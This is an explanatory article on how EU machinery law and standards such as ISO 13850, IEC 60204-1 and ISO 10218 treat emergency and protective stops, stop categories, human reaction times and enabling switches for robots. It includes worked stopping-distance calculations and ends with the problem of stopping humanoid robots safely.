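# Emergency stops and protective stops in machinery and robot safety law, and what they offer AI law

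## How machinery law and its standards treat stopping

Machines that can crush, cut or strike people must be able to stop, and European machinery law treats a stop triggered by a person differently from one triggered by the machine itself. If a person walks towards a robot arm stacking boxes in a factory, a colleague who sees the danger can press a red button to stop the arm. A laser scanner at the base of the arm can also detect the person's legs within a set distance and send the stop signal, even if nobody has noticed the danger.

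A person starts an emergency stop with one deliberate action, such as pressing a button, to avert danger that is present or about to arise. A safeguard, such as a scanner or a gate switch, starts a protective stop without anyone deciding to stop the machine. A maintenance worker who opens the gate in a robot's fence triggers a protective stop even if she didn't know the robot was moving. An emergency stop, by contrast, helps only if someone recognises the danger and can reach the button in time. Machines also have an ordinary stop control, which operators use to end a job when nothing is wrong.

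The wording about a single action comes from the standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2006) defined the emergency stop as a function that a single human action initiates and that serves to avert or reduce hazards to persons, or damage to machinery or work in progress. The 2015 edition keeps the single human action, according to the summary in iTeh Standards' *EN ISO 13850:2015*. A control that required a password or a confirmation would not meet that definition. The control need not be a button. ANSI, the American standards institute, also lists ropes, bars, handles and foot pedals.

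The main statute is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. Its list of definitions includes neither kind of stop. It regulates the emergency stop by name in section 1.2.4.3 of its Annex III, and protective stops through its rules on guards and protective devices (safeguards other than physical barriers, such as light curtains and laser scanners). For example, a movable guard with an interlock must give "a stop command whenever those guards are no longer closed". Robot engineers call the resulting stop a "protective stop".

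### Who the law binds

The Regulation applies to machinery, which for the most part means an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, that has a specific application and is driven by something other than direct human or animal effort. It also covers safety components sold separately, including those that consist only of software. It excludes cars, aircraft, seagoing ships, weapons, most household appliances and ordinary information technology equipment.

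The duties fall mainly on the manufacturer. Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must assess its risks, design and build it to meet the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III, document how it meets them and affix the CE marking. A company that builds a machine for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, as does a business that makes a "substantial modification" to a machine. For example, if a factory speeds up a robot in a way its maker hadn't planned for, and the new risk requires a light curtain that has to be wired into the existing safety controls, the factory takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine.

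Robots usually involve two companies, the robot maker and the integrator. An arm that leaves the maker without a gripper or a task cannot yet perform a specific application, so it normally counts as partly completed machinery. The integrator fits the tool, programs the task and installs the fence or scanner, and is therefore the manufacturer of the finished machine. The integrator also makes most of the decisions about where people may walk and what happens when they do.

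### Essential requirements and harmonised standards

Annex III mostly sets aims, and engineers find the numbers in standards. An emergency stop must halt the hazardous process "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks", but the Annex sets no time limit. A protective device must keep people from reaching moving parts while they move, but the Annex gives no formula for how far the device should be from those parts.

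A manufacturer may satisfy Annex III without following the standards, but it must then justify its approach in its technical documentation. Following a harmonised standard is easier. The European standards bodies CEN and Cenelec write these standards at the European Commission's request, often by adopting an ISO text and adding the prefix "EN". Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, Article 20 of the Regulation gives a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that a product built to the standard meets the essential requirements it covers.

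The presumption has limits. A national authority can still find that a machine fails Annex III because of shortcomings in the standard itself. The European Commission can also cite a standard with a restriction, which withholds the presumption on a particular point. It did this to a forestry standard in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1586* (2023), which lists the machinery standards under the older Machinery Directive. The standard allowed the first access step on certain logging vehicles to be 700 mm high instead of 550 mm, and the Commission concluded that people could slip or fall.

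The standards on that list fall into three types. A-type standards set out basic concepts for all machinery, and applying one alone does not give a full presumption. B-type standards deal with one aspect of safety, or one kind of safeguard, across many machines. They give a presumption only where a machine-specific standard or the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that the solution suits the machine. C-type standards are machine-specific and take precedence over general standards where they differ. A robot integrator therefore starts with the robot standard and turns to the general ones where the robot standard refers to them or leaves a gap.

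Six standards matter most for stopping:

- ISO 12100, the A-type standard, sets out how to assess a machine's risks and reduce them.
- ISO 13850 (B-type) covers what an emergency stop must do, whatever form of energy drives the machine.
- IEC 60204-1 (B-type), from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers the electrical equipment of machines, including what happens to the power during a stop.
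- ISO 13855 (B-type) gives the formulas for placing a safeguard far enough from the danger that the machine stops before a person gets there.
- ISO 13849-1 (B-type) grades how rarely the parts of a control system that carry out a safety function may fail dangerously, a safety function being one that carries out a protective measure and whose failure could increase risk.
- ISO 10218 (C-type) covers industrial robots in its first part and complete robot applications and cells in its second.

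### The order of measures

Manufacturers may not choose freely among ways of reducing a risk. Section 1.1.2(b) of Annex III sets out three steps, which the manufacturer must apply "in the order given":

1. Eliminate the hazard or, if that is not possible, minimise the risk through the design of the machine itself.
2. Take protective measures against the risks that remain.
3. Inform users of whatever risk is left, including any training or protective equipment they need.

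For the robot arm, the first step might be to use a lighter, slower arm, or to add a conveyor that brings the boxes out so that nobody has to walk in. If the arm can still hurt someone, the integrator adds a fence with an interlocked gate, or a scanner. Warning signs and the manual come last and address the risks that remain. An integrator who finds that people can walk into the arm's path and responds with a sign telling them not to has skipped a step.

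Protective stops belong to the second step. Section 1.3.7 repeats the sequence for moving parts. The manufacturer must design them so that contact cannot cause accidents or, where risks persist, fit guards or protective devices, many of which work by stopping the machine.

The emergency stop is harder to place. The manufacturer builds it in, so it is closer to the second step than to the third, but Annex III makes it a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. iTeh Standards likewise describes it as complementary to other protective measures. In practice, this makes the two kinds of stop unequal. Removing every emergency stop button from a compliant robot cell would make it non-compliant, but a working scanner would still protect a person walking towards the arm. If the scanner were removed instead, that person would depend on somebody watching and reacting in time.

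This order makes practical sense because each step down depends more on what people do. A hazard that the designer has removed cannot hurt a tired worker or a visitor who has never seen the machine. A scanner has to work, but nobody has to remember it. A warning works only if people read it and act on it. The emergency stop shares some of this weakness because it does nothing until someone activates it.

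European Union law allows for machines that cannot fully follow the order. A requirement applies only where the corresponding hazard exists, and if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet an objective fully, the machine must come as close to it as possible. Some work, such as feeding wood into a saw, brings hands near moving parts. For such machines, Annex III calls for guards over the parts of the blade that are not cutting and adjustable guards that restrict access to the rest. Safety then depends more on the operator than it does with a fenced robot.

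### Dates, and the missing list of standards

The Regulation entered into force on 19 July 2023 and applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC. It applies directly, whereas member states had to write the Directive into national law. There is no transition period in which manufacturers can choose between the old and new rules, according to Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026). The rules that apply to each machine depend on when it is first supplied on the EU market, so a distributor who received a robot from its manufacturer on 19 January 2027 may still sell it under the old rules. A 2026 amendment gives the Commission until August 2028 to transfer AI-specific safeguards into the Regulation, according to Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*.

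Most of the Directive's requirements carry over, but its list of standards does not do so automatically, which leaves manufacturers in an awkward position. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026), published on 7 September 2026, cites under the old Directive the new editions of both parts of the robot standard (EN ISO 10218-1:2025 and 10218-2:2025) and of the standard on placing safeguards (EN ISO 13855:2024). The same decision repeals the Directive's whole list from 20 January 2027, so those citations will last 135 days.

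By late October 2026, the Commission had not cited any of the stop or robot standards under the new Regulation. It was still preparing its first list and expected to publish it before the end of the year, according to *New Machinery Regulation*, a status page that the compliance software seller IBF Solutions last amended on 21 October. In April, the Commission's machinery expert group had heard that publication was "a matter of priority" (*Draft MEG meeting minutes*, 2026). The Commission expects to carry over the vast majority of the more than 800 standards on the old list, some with restrictions where the Regulation has added or changed a requirement.

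Those restrictions could affect stopping. In October the Commission showed the expert group an example of a possible restriction, using a standard for two-roll mills, which process rubber and plastics. IBF Solutions reports that the possible restrictions concerned protection against corruption of software and data, the safety and reliability of control systems, and risks from moving parts. Automatic stops depend heavily on the requirements in the last two areas. The robot standards may not be treated the same way, because CEN and Cenelec are checking each standard separately against the new requirements.

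If the list comes late, the manufacturer of a robot cell built to the 2025 standards will have to show compliance with Annex III point by point, although the cell will be no more dangerous than before. Makers of sensors that detect the presence of people have more to lose. Their products fall under Annex I, Part B, so they may assess their own products only if they follow harmonised standards covering all the relevant requirements. Without such a standard, the maker of a laser scanner must go to a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. Certificates issued under the Directive stay valid until they expire, so the delay would probably affect mostly new models.

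Emergency stop devices are not on that list, and their makers can assess their own products either way. This fits the order of measures. When the Commission considers adding a safety component to the list, it must weigh how likely serious consequences are if the component fails. A scanner that misses a person can remove the main protection.

### The United States

American law places the duty on the employer instead of the manufacturer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no rule specific to industrial robots and relies on its general rules for guarding machines and for isolating their energy during maintenance. The robot industry follows ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American version of ISO 10218. That standard is voluntary and carries no presumption of conformity of the kind European law grants, but OSHA can use it as evidence that an industry knew of a hazard and of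 ways to reduce it.

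## The emergency stop and the person who presses it

Section 1.2.4.3 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation covers emergency stops. It is less than a page long, and most of it concerns the moments just before and after somebody presses the button.

### What Annex III requires

Manufacturers must fit a machine with one or more emergency stop devices. For the robot arm that stacks boxes, an integrator might put one button on the control panel, one beside the gate in the fence and one on the teach pendant, the hand-held unit that technicians use to program the arm.

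Emergency stop controls must be clearly identifiable, clearly visible and quickly accessible. Section 1.2.2, on controls in general, requires most controls to be outside danger zones but allows emergency stops and teach pendants inside, where a person in trouble may need them. It also requires manufacturers to pay particular attention to how much force an emergency stop can withstand, presumably because people hit it hard in a panic.

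The requirements to stop as quickly as possible and to create no additional risks can conflict. If a robot arm is holding a heavy box by suction and the stop cuts power to the vacuum pump, the box may fall on the person in danger. A designer may therefore keep the pump running, or brake the arm under control before cutting its power. Where necessary, the emergency stop device must also trigger safeguard movements or let someone trigger them. If a pair of rollers has caught a worker's hand, stopping them leaves the hand trapped, so the rollers may need to open or reverse.

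Once someone has pressed the button, the stop command must last until someone deliberately releases it. Most buttons do this by staying down until a person twists or pulls them. The button must not be able to lock in the pressed position without sending the stop command. Otherwise a faulty button could stay down and appear to have worked while the machine kept running.

Releasing the button must not restart the machine. It only permits a restart, which normally takes a separate action at the start control. If a worker presses the button because a colleague is caught under a robot arm, and a third person who can't see either of them releases the button, the arm must stay still.

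The emergency stop must also work at all times, whatever mode the machine is in. A robot cell usually has an automatic mode for production and a manual mode for programming and repairs, and the mode the operator selects overrides everything except the emergency stop. On a machine with several control positions, using one normally locks out the others, but the emergency stops at all of them still work. When machines work together, the stop controls must also be able to halt related equipment that could be dangerous if it kept running, such as the conveyor that feeds boxes to the arm.

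Two kinds of machinery need no emergency stop. The first is machinery where the device would not lessen the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not enable the special measures that the danger requires. An example might be a machine with a heavy flywheel that takes just as long to run down whichever control the operator uses. The second is portable machinery that people hold or guide by hand, such as a drill. Users must normally be able to reach the start and stop controls without letting go of the handles, and the tool must not create a risk by continuing to run after they let go.

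Under the backup rule, an integrator cannot install an emergency stop button at every corner of the cell instead of the scanner.

### What ISO 13850 adds

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the third edition of ISO 13850, covers the same ground in more detail. It is still the published edition. ISO confirmed it in December 2020 and began another periodic review in October 2025.

One of its rules, which has no direct counterpart in Annex III, requires designers to build the emergency stop so that a person deciding whether to press it does not have to consider the consequences. A worker who sees a colleague's sleeve caught in a conveyor should not have to wonder whether the stop will drop a load or ruin a batch. The designer must work through those consequences beforehand, and once someone presses the stop, the machine must come to a safe stop without further intervention.

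Although the emergency stop takes priority over all other functions, it must not impair other protective functions. ISO's examples are releasing trapped people and suppressing fires. Some equipment may therefore have to keep running after someone presses the stop. A magnetic chuck, which holds a workpiece in place, could release a spinning part if the stop cut its power.

While the stop is active, no start command may affect the operations it has halted. ISO also notes that an emergency stop does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up. If a maintenance technician presses the button and climbs into the cell, someone else could release the button and press start. Locking the power supply in the off position guards against that.

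#### Which machines a button stops

Designers also have to decide each button's span of control, the section of machinery it stops. In a hall with three robot cells, one button could stop all three or only the nearest. With a wide span, the person pressing doesn't need to know the layout, but the button also halts cells where nothing is wrong, which makes people more reluctant to press it. With narrow spans, a visitor may press the wrong button and leave the dangerous robot running. The rule that the person pressing should not have to consider the effects favours wide spans, or at least spans that are obvious from where the person stands.

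#### Buttons that may not be live

The actuator, the part a person pushes or pulls, is red, and any background behind it is yellow, so that people can find it on a machine they have never used. A shroud around the button can prevent accidental presses, but one that is too deep would get in the way of the user's palm.

With wireless controls, someone in an emergency may also grab a teach pendant that can't stop the robot, because a pendant with a flat battery, or one paired with a different robot, has the same red button as a working one. Annex III requires that a failed wireless connection not lead to a hazardous situation, but that doesn't help a person who presses a button that was never connected to the machine. Manufacturers can fit a button that lights up only while it is live, or a cover that closes over the button when it is inactive. Where neither is practical, the employer can store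 unused pendants out of sight. ISO 13850 has separate clauses on emergency stops on portable control stations and on resetting cableless ones.

### How quickly people press a stop

These rules govern how easily a person can reach the button and what the machine does once they press it. The person must also notice the danger and decide to act, and designers have much less influence over that. Most measurements of this date from the 1980s, when technicians often programmed robots at close range. In one welding shop from that period, an operator reprogramming the arm stood 25 to 50 cm from the welding nozzle.

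Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divided the total time *T* into three parts:

*T* = *T*p + *T*d + *T*m

*T*p is the time a person takes to perceive the movement and recognise it as potentially dangerous, typically 50 to 200 milliseconds but longer if the arm is hard to see or the person is busy. *T*d is the time taken to decide. *T*m is the time the hand takes to reach the button, which depends on the distance to the button, *D*, and its size, *S*:

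*T*m = *I* × log₂(*D*/*S* + 0.5)

The constant *I* is about 70 to 120 milliseconds. For a button 2.5 cm across and 30 cm from the hand, the formula gives a time of 0.26 to 0.44 seconds.

The press comes too late if the arm reaches the person within *T*. The arm's travel time is its distance from the person divided by its speed (the paper prints this fraction upside down). An arm 30 cm away and moving at 25 cm per second arrives in 1.2 seconds. At one metre per second it arrives in 0.3 seconds, and the hand movement alone could take that long.

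#### Deciding not to press

A person can also see the movement in time and wrongly decide that it is safe. Helander and colleagues modelled this with signal detection theory, which describes how people separate rare signals from background noise. The observer sets a threshold for how suspicious a movement must look before pressing, and the best threshold is:

*β* = ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × *g*

Here *p* is the share of movements that are dangerous, and *g* compares how bad it is to stop a safe robot with how bad it is to miss a dangerous one. If one movement in 1,000 is dangerous and the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold *β* is 999. The observer should then press only if a dangerous movement is at least 999 times as likely as a safe one to produce what they see. If missing a dangerous movement is 999 times as bad as stopping a safe robot, the threshold falls to 1.

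People choose less extreme thresholds than the theory predicts, but the formula shows how an employer can make a button less useful without changing the button itself. A worker who expects trouble for halting production will wait for stronger evidence of danger before pressing it. Helander and colleagues mention pressure to keep the line moving and a high penalty for restarting the robot. The reset rules add a little to that penalty, because someone has to release the button and restart the machine.

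#### What the experiments found

Helander and colleagues also ran a pilot experiment in which nine men aged 20 to 60 watched a robot arm move to a target and back, 20 to 30 times per trial. On three of those movements, placed at random, the arm went past the target and the men had to hit a palm button. At 15 cm per second they took about 400 milliseconds, and the arm overran by 6 cm. At 45 cm per second they took about 250 milliseconds, because the faster overrun was easier to see, but the arm overran by 10.9 cm. Cutting the speed to a third therefore reduced the overrun by less than half.

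A Japanese experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues in 1984 found slower reactions. *Human Motor Reactions to Dangerous Motions in Robot Operations* (Helander and Karwan, 1987) reports that the subjects included seven male students, three women and one older person. They pressed a button on the pendant to make the arm rise, but it came towards them instead, as if they had pressed the wrong button, and they had to let go to stop it. The conference paper by Helander, Karwan and Etherton describes the response as pressing a stop button, but the longer report gives more detail. The average reaction time was 0.53 seconds, and two standard deviations above the average was 1.42 seconds, so some people were probably far slower than others.

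That slower figure supported a Japanese recommendation of 14 cm per second for programming robots. At that speed the arm covers about 20 cm in 1.42 seconds, and a technician's face might be 20 to 30 cm away. American and international standards set a limit of 25 cm per second, which Helander and Karwan called "clearly arbitrary". At that speed the arm covers about 35 cm in 1.42 seconds and could reach the technician's face. OSHA's technical manual still gives the same limit, 250 mm per second, for teaching a robot.

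People may also misjudge how much room they need. In an experiment by Nagamachi, which Helander and Karwan describe, subjects stood as close to an approaching arm as they thought safe. The median distance was 1.3 cm when the arm moved at 14 cm per second and 19.5 cm when it moved at 46 cm per second. The arm would have crossed those gaps in about 0.09 and 0.42 seconds, less time than the average reaction took in Sugimoto's experiment. Helander and Karwan thought Nagamachi's results hard to interpret because his subjects were students in a university laboratory. Experienced operators might keep further back, or familiarity might bring them closer.

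The design of the button makes a smaller difference. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, tested two button sizes in ten positions on a mock pendant. Twelve men aged 21 to 30 each made 60 stops when a robot moved erratically. The timer started when the hand left a touch pad, so it recorded only the reach and the press. Average times ranged from 0.110 seconds for a one-inch button on the front of the pendant to 0.169 seconds for a half-inch button on its left side. Collins recommended putting the button on the same surface as the other keys and making it larger than half an inch. A robot moving at 25 cm per second would travel only about 1.5 cm further with the slowest design than with the fastest.

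These experiments probably overstate how well the emergency stop works in practice. Collins told his subjects that the robot malfunctioned often, let them practise 20 stops and put them behind a plywood barrier. The men in the Helander pilot knew there would be overruns and had nothing else to do. A technician adjusting a weld has other things to look at, and may not expect a malfunction if the robot has worked properly all week.

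The technician may not notice the robot moving at all. *Safe manual control of slow-moving industrial robots* (1987) suggests that this may be the main problem, because the work takes up so much of the technician's attention. *A Robot Safety Experiment Varying Robot Speed and Contrast*, a follow-up experiment with nine men, therefore examined how often they failed to respond as well as how far the arm overran. Noticing is harder because a robot that is still may have finished its job or broken down, or it may be waiting for a signal to move again.

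The operator also has to be able to reach the emergency stop while working. Helander and Karwan studied the welding shop over six working days. Operators there cleaned the robot's welding tip about 30 times a day and, according to the task analysis, could not reach the emergency stop from where they did it.

Later research has not made these numbers much more certain. *Review of experimental studies on human-robot system situations and their design implications* (Beauchamp and Stobbe, 1995) found only 11 experimental studies of human performance with robots. *A Comprehensive Narrative Review of Abrupt Movements in Human–Robot Interaction* (2026) found 13 relevant papers on industrial arms. Seven of them dealt with abrupt movements by the robot, covering topics such as controller faults, misread human movements and sudden halts to avoid collisions. Virtual reality now lets researchers study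 reactions without putting anyone at risk, and *The effectiveness of virtual environments in developing collaborative strategies* (2018) used it to compare responses to predictable and unpredictable robot motion. But nobody seems to have directly repeated the 1980s stop-button experiments with modern robots. The published times come from a few dozen people, most of them men, so they are better read as rough estimates than as design values.

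### Switches that respond to letting go or clenching

Some work has to be done close to a robot that can move. Some machines must therefore be able to run with a guard open or a protective device switched off. For these machines, section 1.2.5 of Annex III requires the selected mode to disable all other modes and to allow hazardous functions only under reduced risk. The operator must also keep a control activated the whole time. If the manufacturer cannot meet all the section's conditions at once, the mode must activate other protective measures.

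On a robot, the sustained control is usually an enabling switch on the teach pendant. The simplest version has two positions. The robot can move while the technician squeezes the switch and stops when she lets go. Some people let go when startled and others grip harder, and Control Design's *Machinery Safeguarding Design* points out that a two-position switch protects only people who let go. If a technician clenches her hand as the arm swings towards her, the switch lets the robot keep moving.

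The three-position switch deals with both reactions by letting the robot move only while the technician holds the switch in its middle position. ManualsLib's *Operation of enabling switches* quotes an edition of the American robot standard R15.06 that requires the robot to stop when she releases the switch or squeezes it past the middle. A note to that rule refers to tests in which people reacted in both ways. IDEC, which makes these switches, says in *What is a 3-position enabling switch?* that nobody can predict which reaction a startled person will have.

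The two reactions can lead to slightly different stops. On the robots that Universal Robots' *3PE Teach Pendant Button Functions* describes, letting go of the switch stops the arm but leaves the power on and the brakes released. Squeezing it fully puts the robot into a separate stop state. The switch works only in manual mode, so it gives no protection during automatic production.

An enabling switch is closer to a protective stop than to an emergency stop, because neither reflex, letting go or clenching, involves a decision. The hand also doesn't have to reach for a button. In the Helander model, decision time (*T*d) and movement time (*T*m) shrink, but perception time (*T*p) remains. A technician who hasn't noticed the arm moving will keep holding the switch in the middle position, and the arm will keep moving. Letting go also takes time, and if Helander and Karwan's description is right,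 the 0.53 seconds Sugimoto measured was how long people took to release a button.

The switch also does little for anyone else in the cell. If a colleague is standing behind the arm, the technician with the pendant has to see the danger and react for both of them. The robot therefore still has to move slowly in manual mode, and the pendant still has an emergency stop button.

### Dangers the designer did not foresee

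The main reason to keep the button, despite these reaction times, is that a person can use it to respond to dangers nobody anticipated. An operator can recognise a smell of burning, a stack of boxes starting to lean or a shout from the next cell as a reason to stop, while a scanner will not respond to any of them. Under ISO 13850, the emergency stop is meant for emergencies that arise from people's behaviour or from an unexpected hazardous event, including those that occur while the machine is running normally.

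Such events are plausible even in a well-designed cell. OSHA warns that errors or breakdowns in conveyors, clamps and process sensors can make a robot react unexpectedly even if the robot itself is working as designed. A program may also contain movements so rare that the people working beside the robot have never seen them.

But unforeseen dangers often develop quickly. OSHA describes a service worker who cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor sent its signal, and the robot resumed its path and struck him. Perhaps nobody had foreseen that cleaning the reflector could start the robot, but an emergency stop would have been little use to him once it moved. OSHA's possible explanations include insufficient safeguarding and the failure to consider locking out the power, both of which would have had to be corrected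 before he started cleaning.

The argument works better for dangers that take several seconds to develop, or that a late stop can still reduce. Trapping is the clearest case, since even a slow robot can pin someone against a post. A colleague who presses the button may not prevent the contact, but can keep the arm from pushing harder. If no colleague is nearby, the trapped person may be unable to reach the button.

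Designing the stop also takes foresight. The designer has to decide where the button goes, which machines it halts and what keeps its power afterwards. If a conveyor is outside the button's span of control, pressing the button will not stop the rollers that have caught someone's sleeve. If a robot arm has pinned someone and its brakes lock when it stops, that person stays pinned until rescuers can move the arm. The button can therefore protect against a cause the designer never imagined, but only if stopping is the right response and the designer has made it safe to stop.

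## Stop categories 0, 1 and 2: how a machine comes to rest

Pressing an emergency stop or opening a gate only sends a stop command. What the motors do next depends on the stop category, a number from 0 to 2. The categories come from IEC 60204-1, the standard on the electrical equipment of machines, and Werner, Zilligen and colleagues (2019), in *Safe drive controls with frequency inverters*, explain them for designers:

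- Category 0: the machine immediately cuts power to its actuators, the motors and cylinders that produce movement. IEC 60204-1 calls this an uncontrolled stop.
- Category 1: the machine uses its power to brake and cuts the power once it has stopped.
- Category 2: the machine brakes in the same way but keeps the power available after it has stopped.

An uncontrolled stop can still involve a brake. The 2006 edition of ISO 13850 also included mechanical disconnection, such as opening a clutch, in category 0, with braking where necessary.

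An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, and the manufacturer chooses between them based on the risk assessment. This rule comes from IEC 60204-1, as repeated in a manual from JVL, a maker of motor drives. It concerns only power to actuators that could cause a hazardous situation, so the lights in a robot cell can stay on.

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation does not use the category numbers but makes a similar distinction. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy supply to the actuators concerned. Section 1.2.4.2 allows an "operational stop", which corresponds to category 2 and leaves the energy on for operational reasons, provided that "the stop condition shall be monitored and maintained".

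Category 2 is probably excluded from emergency stops because the person pressing the button may not know what has gone wrong. If the fault is in the motor's controller and the power stays on, the controller could move the machine again. wenglor's *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from a sensor manufacturer, goes further and restricts category 2 to changes of operating mode. That seems too narrow, since Werner and colleagues give examples in which opening a safety guard triggers a category 2 stop.

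### What happens in the motor drive

Many machines use a frequency inverter, which sets a motor's speed by switching electricity on and off in rapid pulses. Another standard, IEC 61800-5-2, defines a drive function for each stop category.

Safe torque off (STO) produces a category 0 stop by cutting the power that could turn the motor. The inverter can do this by blocking the pulses that trigger its power semiconductors, or a contactor (a heavy-duty switch) can disconnect the inverter from the mains or the motor from the inverter. The motor then coasts, and STO does not monitor where it comes to rest. Pilz, a maker of safety controls, says that this uncontrolled coasting is undesirable in practice and that designers usually combine STO with a controlled stop or use it only to prevent a restart. STO does not protect electricians from electric shock, because parts of the drive can remain live.

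Safe stop 1 (SS1) produces a category 1 stop. The drive slows the motor and then activates STO. In the simplest version, SS1-t, a timer activates STO after a fixed delay, whether or not the motor has slowed down. Nothing monitors the braking, so the motor could keep running or even accelerate until the timer runs out. SS1-r monitors the deceleration and activates STO as soon as it detects a fault.

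Werner and colleagues consider SS1-r essential for a sugar centrifuge, whose drum can weigh several tonnes. If the drum becomes unbalanced, the drive must stop it before it breaks loose. A faulty drive that accelerated the drum until a timer ran out would make the danger worse.

Safe stop 2 (SS2) produces a category 2 stop. The drive slows the motor as in SS1, but then switches to a safe operating stop (SOS) instead of STO. The motor stays powered and resists outside forces, while a monitoring function checks that it does not move more than a set amount from its stopping position. If it moves further, the drive activates STO. With SS2, a machinist can open a lathe's guard and measure a workpiece, and the lathe can then continue from where it stopped.

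Both parts of the 2025 robot standard, ISO (2025) and iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2*, include a safety function called "monitored-standstill". It applies the same idea to a robot, whose arm stands still with its drives powered while the function checks that it does not move. A worker could then place a part in the gripper without the robot having to power up again.

Product labels do not always match the definitions exactly. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* says a category 2 stop keeps the arm on its programmed path and leaves the drives powered, but a footnote classes the company's category 2 stops as either SS1 or SS2. Under IEC 61800-5-2, SS1 ends with the power off. Werner and colleagues warn that drives can behave differently even when their makers use the same terms, so an integrator has to check each product's manual.

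### A worked example

Suppose a robot arm rides on a carriage along a level rail. Together they weigh 500 kg and move at 2 m/s. The drive takes 0.1 seconds to react to a stop signal, and the carriage keeps its speed during that time. Friction alone then slows it by 0.5 m/s every second, while friction and the motor together slow it by 4 m/s every second. These figures are illustrative.

If *v* is the speed, *t*₀ the reaction time and *a* the deceleration, the stopping time *t* and stopping distance *s* are:

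*t* = *t*₀ + *v*/*a*

*s* = *v* × *t*₀ + *v*²/(2*a*)

After a power cut, the carriage coasts for 4 seconds and covers 4 metres. Controlled braking stops it in half a second and half a metre. In both cases, it also travels 20 cm during the reaction time.

The motor can also fail during a controlled stop. If it pushes the carriage forwards with the force it should have used for braking, about 1,750 newtons, the carriage gains 3 m/s every second. With SS1-t and a timer set to 0.6 seconds, the carriage reaches 3.8 m/s before the power goes off. With SS1-r, it reaches only 2.3 m/s if the monitoring detects the fault in 0.1 seconds.

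| Type of stop | Stopping time | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| Category 0, coasting | 4.1 s | 4.2 m |
| Category 1, braking works | 0.6 s | 0.7 m |
| Category 1 with SS1-t, motor accelerates | 8.3 s | 16.4 m |
| Category 1 with SS1-r, motor accelerates | 4.8 s | 5.7 m |

On a real rail, the carriage would probably hit the end stop before travelling 16 metres. Even with SS1-r, the faulty carriage travels further than it would after an immediate power cut, because the drive can only respond to the fault by letting the carriage coast. A mechanical brake that closes when it loses power would shorten every coasting distance. If the brake were as strong as the motor and closed immediately, a category 0 stop would be as short as the controlled one.

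Speed matters more than reaction time here. Doubling the speed to 4 m/s raises the coasting distance from 4 to 16 metres, because the distance grows with the square of the speed. Where light curtains and scanners are placed depends on the stopping time. The 2025 robot standard has a mandatory annex on measuring stopping time and distance, and it includes safety functions for limiting both.

### When cutting the power creates the danger

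Werner and colleagues assume in their example circuits that a machine is in a safe state once its drive has no power. In a safe state, the machine no longer creates the danger in question. The assumption holds for the carriage on its level rail, which rolls to a halt and stays there, but not for a load hanging from a motor, which can fall when the power is cut.

Suppose a vertical axis is holding a heavy part and its brake takes 0.2 seconds to close after the power goes off. Without friction, the part falls about 20 cm in that time and reaches 2 m/s. A designer can avoid this by keeping the motor powered until the brake has closed, which makes this a category 1 stop.

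But that solution works only while there is power. A designer can choose the category of a planned stop, but a blackout cuts the power without warning, so the machine must also be safe after an unplanned category 0 stop. Under section 1.2.6 of Annex III, an interruption of the power supply must not lead to a hazardous situation, and no moving part, or piece the machine is holding, may fall or be ejected. For lifting machinery, section 4.1.2.6 adds that loads must not creep dangerously or fall freely and unexpectedly, even if the power fails completely.

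Suspended loads therefore need something that holds them without power. Schneider Electric tells users of its drives that only a suitable external brake, used as a safety measure, can do this. On a hydraulic cylinder, a non-return valve can hold the load by keeping the fluid from flowing back.

The brake then becomes part of the safety function. Engineers normally leave the motor out when they assess a stop under ISO 13849-1, because a failed motor usually stops producing movement. Where gravity or another outside force acts on the machine, Werner and colleagues include both the motor and the brake, because the load could drop if either fails.

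Category 2 does not remove this problem. Werner and colleagues describe a vertical axis that stops when someone opens a guard and then holds its load under SOS. If the monitoring detects that the load is moving, it activates STO, which removes the force holding the load up. The need for further protection depends on whether people may be in the danger zone.

A suction gripper will fail in a blackout even if its pump keeps running during a stop, but a gripper held closed by springs would keep its grip. Machines must normally be isolated from all their energy sources for maintenance, but section 1.6.3 of Annex III lets certain circuits stay connected to hold parts if the manufacturer takes special steps to protect operators.

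### Robots that fall when they lose power

A robot arm bolted to the floor can have brakes in its joints that hold it in place once they close. A humanoid robot stays upright by constantly adjusting its balance, which takes power, so locking its joints in mid-step may only make it fall over stiffly instead of collapsing.

Cutting the power to a humanoid robot can make it fall and endanger a person it would not otherwise have touched. By a rough calculation, a rigid body 1.7 metres tall, with its weight spread evenly, that tips over from a lean of 5 degrees reaches the floor in about 1.2 seconds, and its head lands at about 7 m/s. A limp robot would fold at the knees and fall differently, but it could still hit someone standing nearby.

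The existing robot standards do not deal with this properly. IEEE (2025), the professional association of electrical engineers, found that most of them assume a robot is fixed in place or stays upright without active control. For industrial use, BSI, the British standards body, found that ISO 3691-4, on driverless trucks, excludes robots that balance actively, that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and that ISO 13482, on service robots, does not cover industrial workplaces.

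#### Possible solutions

One solution is for the robot to crouch or sit down before it cuts its power, which would be a category 1 stop. This seems compatible with the rules on emergency stops, since ISO (2015) accepts that stopping a machine in an appropriate manner may require a predetermined shutdown sequence. But sitting down takes time, during which the motors stay powered and a person may be close by. It also depends on the balance control, which may be what has failed.

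The robot could instead stay standing with its power on, as in a category 2 stop. That might suit a protective stop, for example when someone walks too close, but it would not satisfy the rule for emergency stops. The robot would also have to keep making small movements to balance, and a function that monitors its standstill would have to distinguish these from the start of a dangerous movement.

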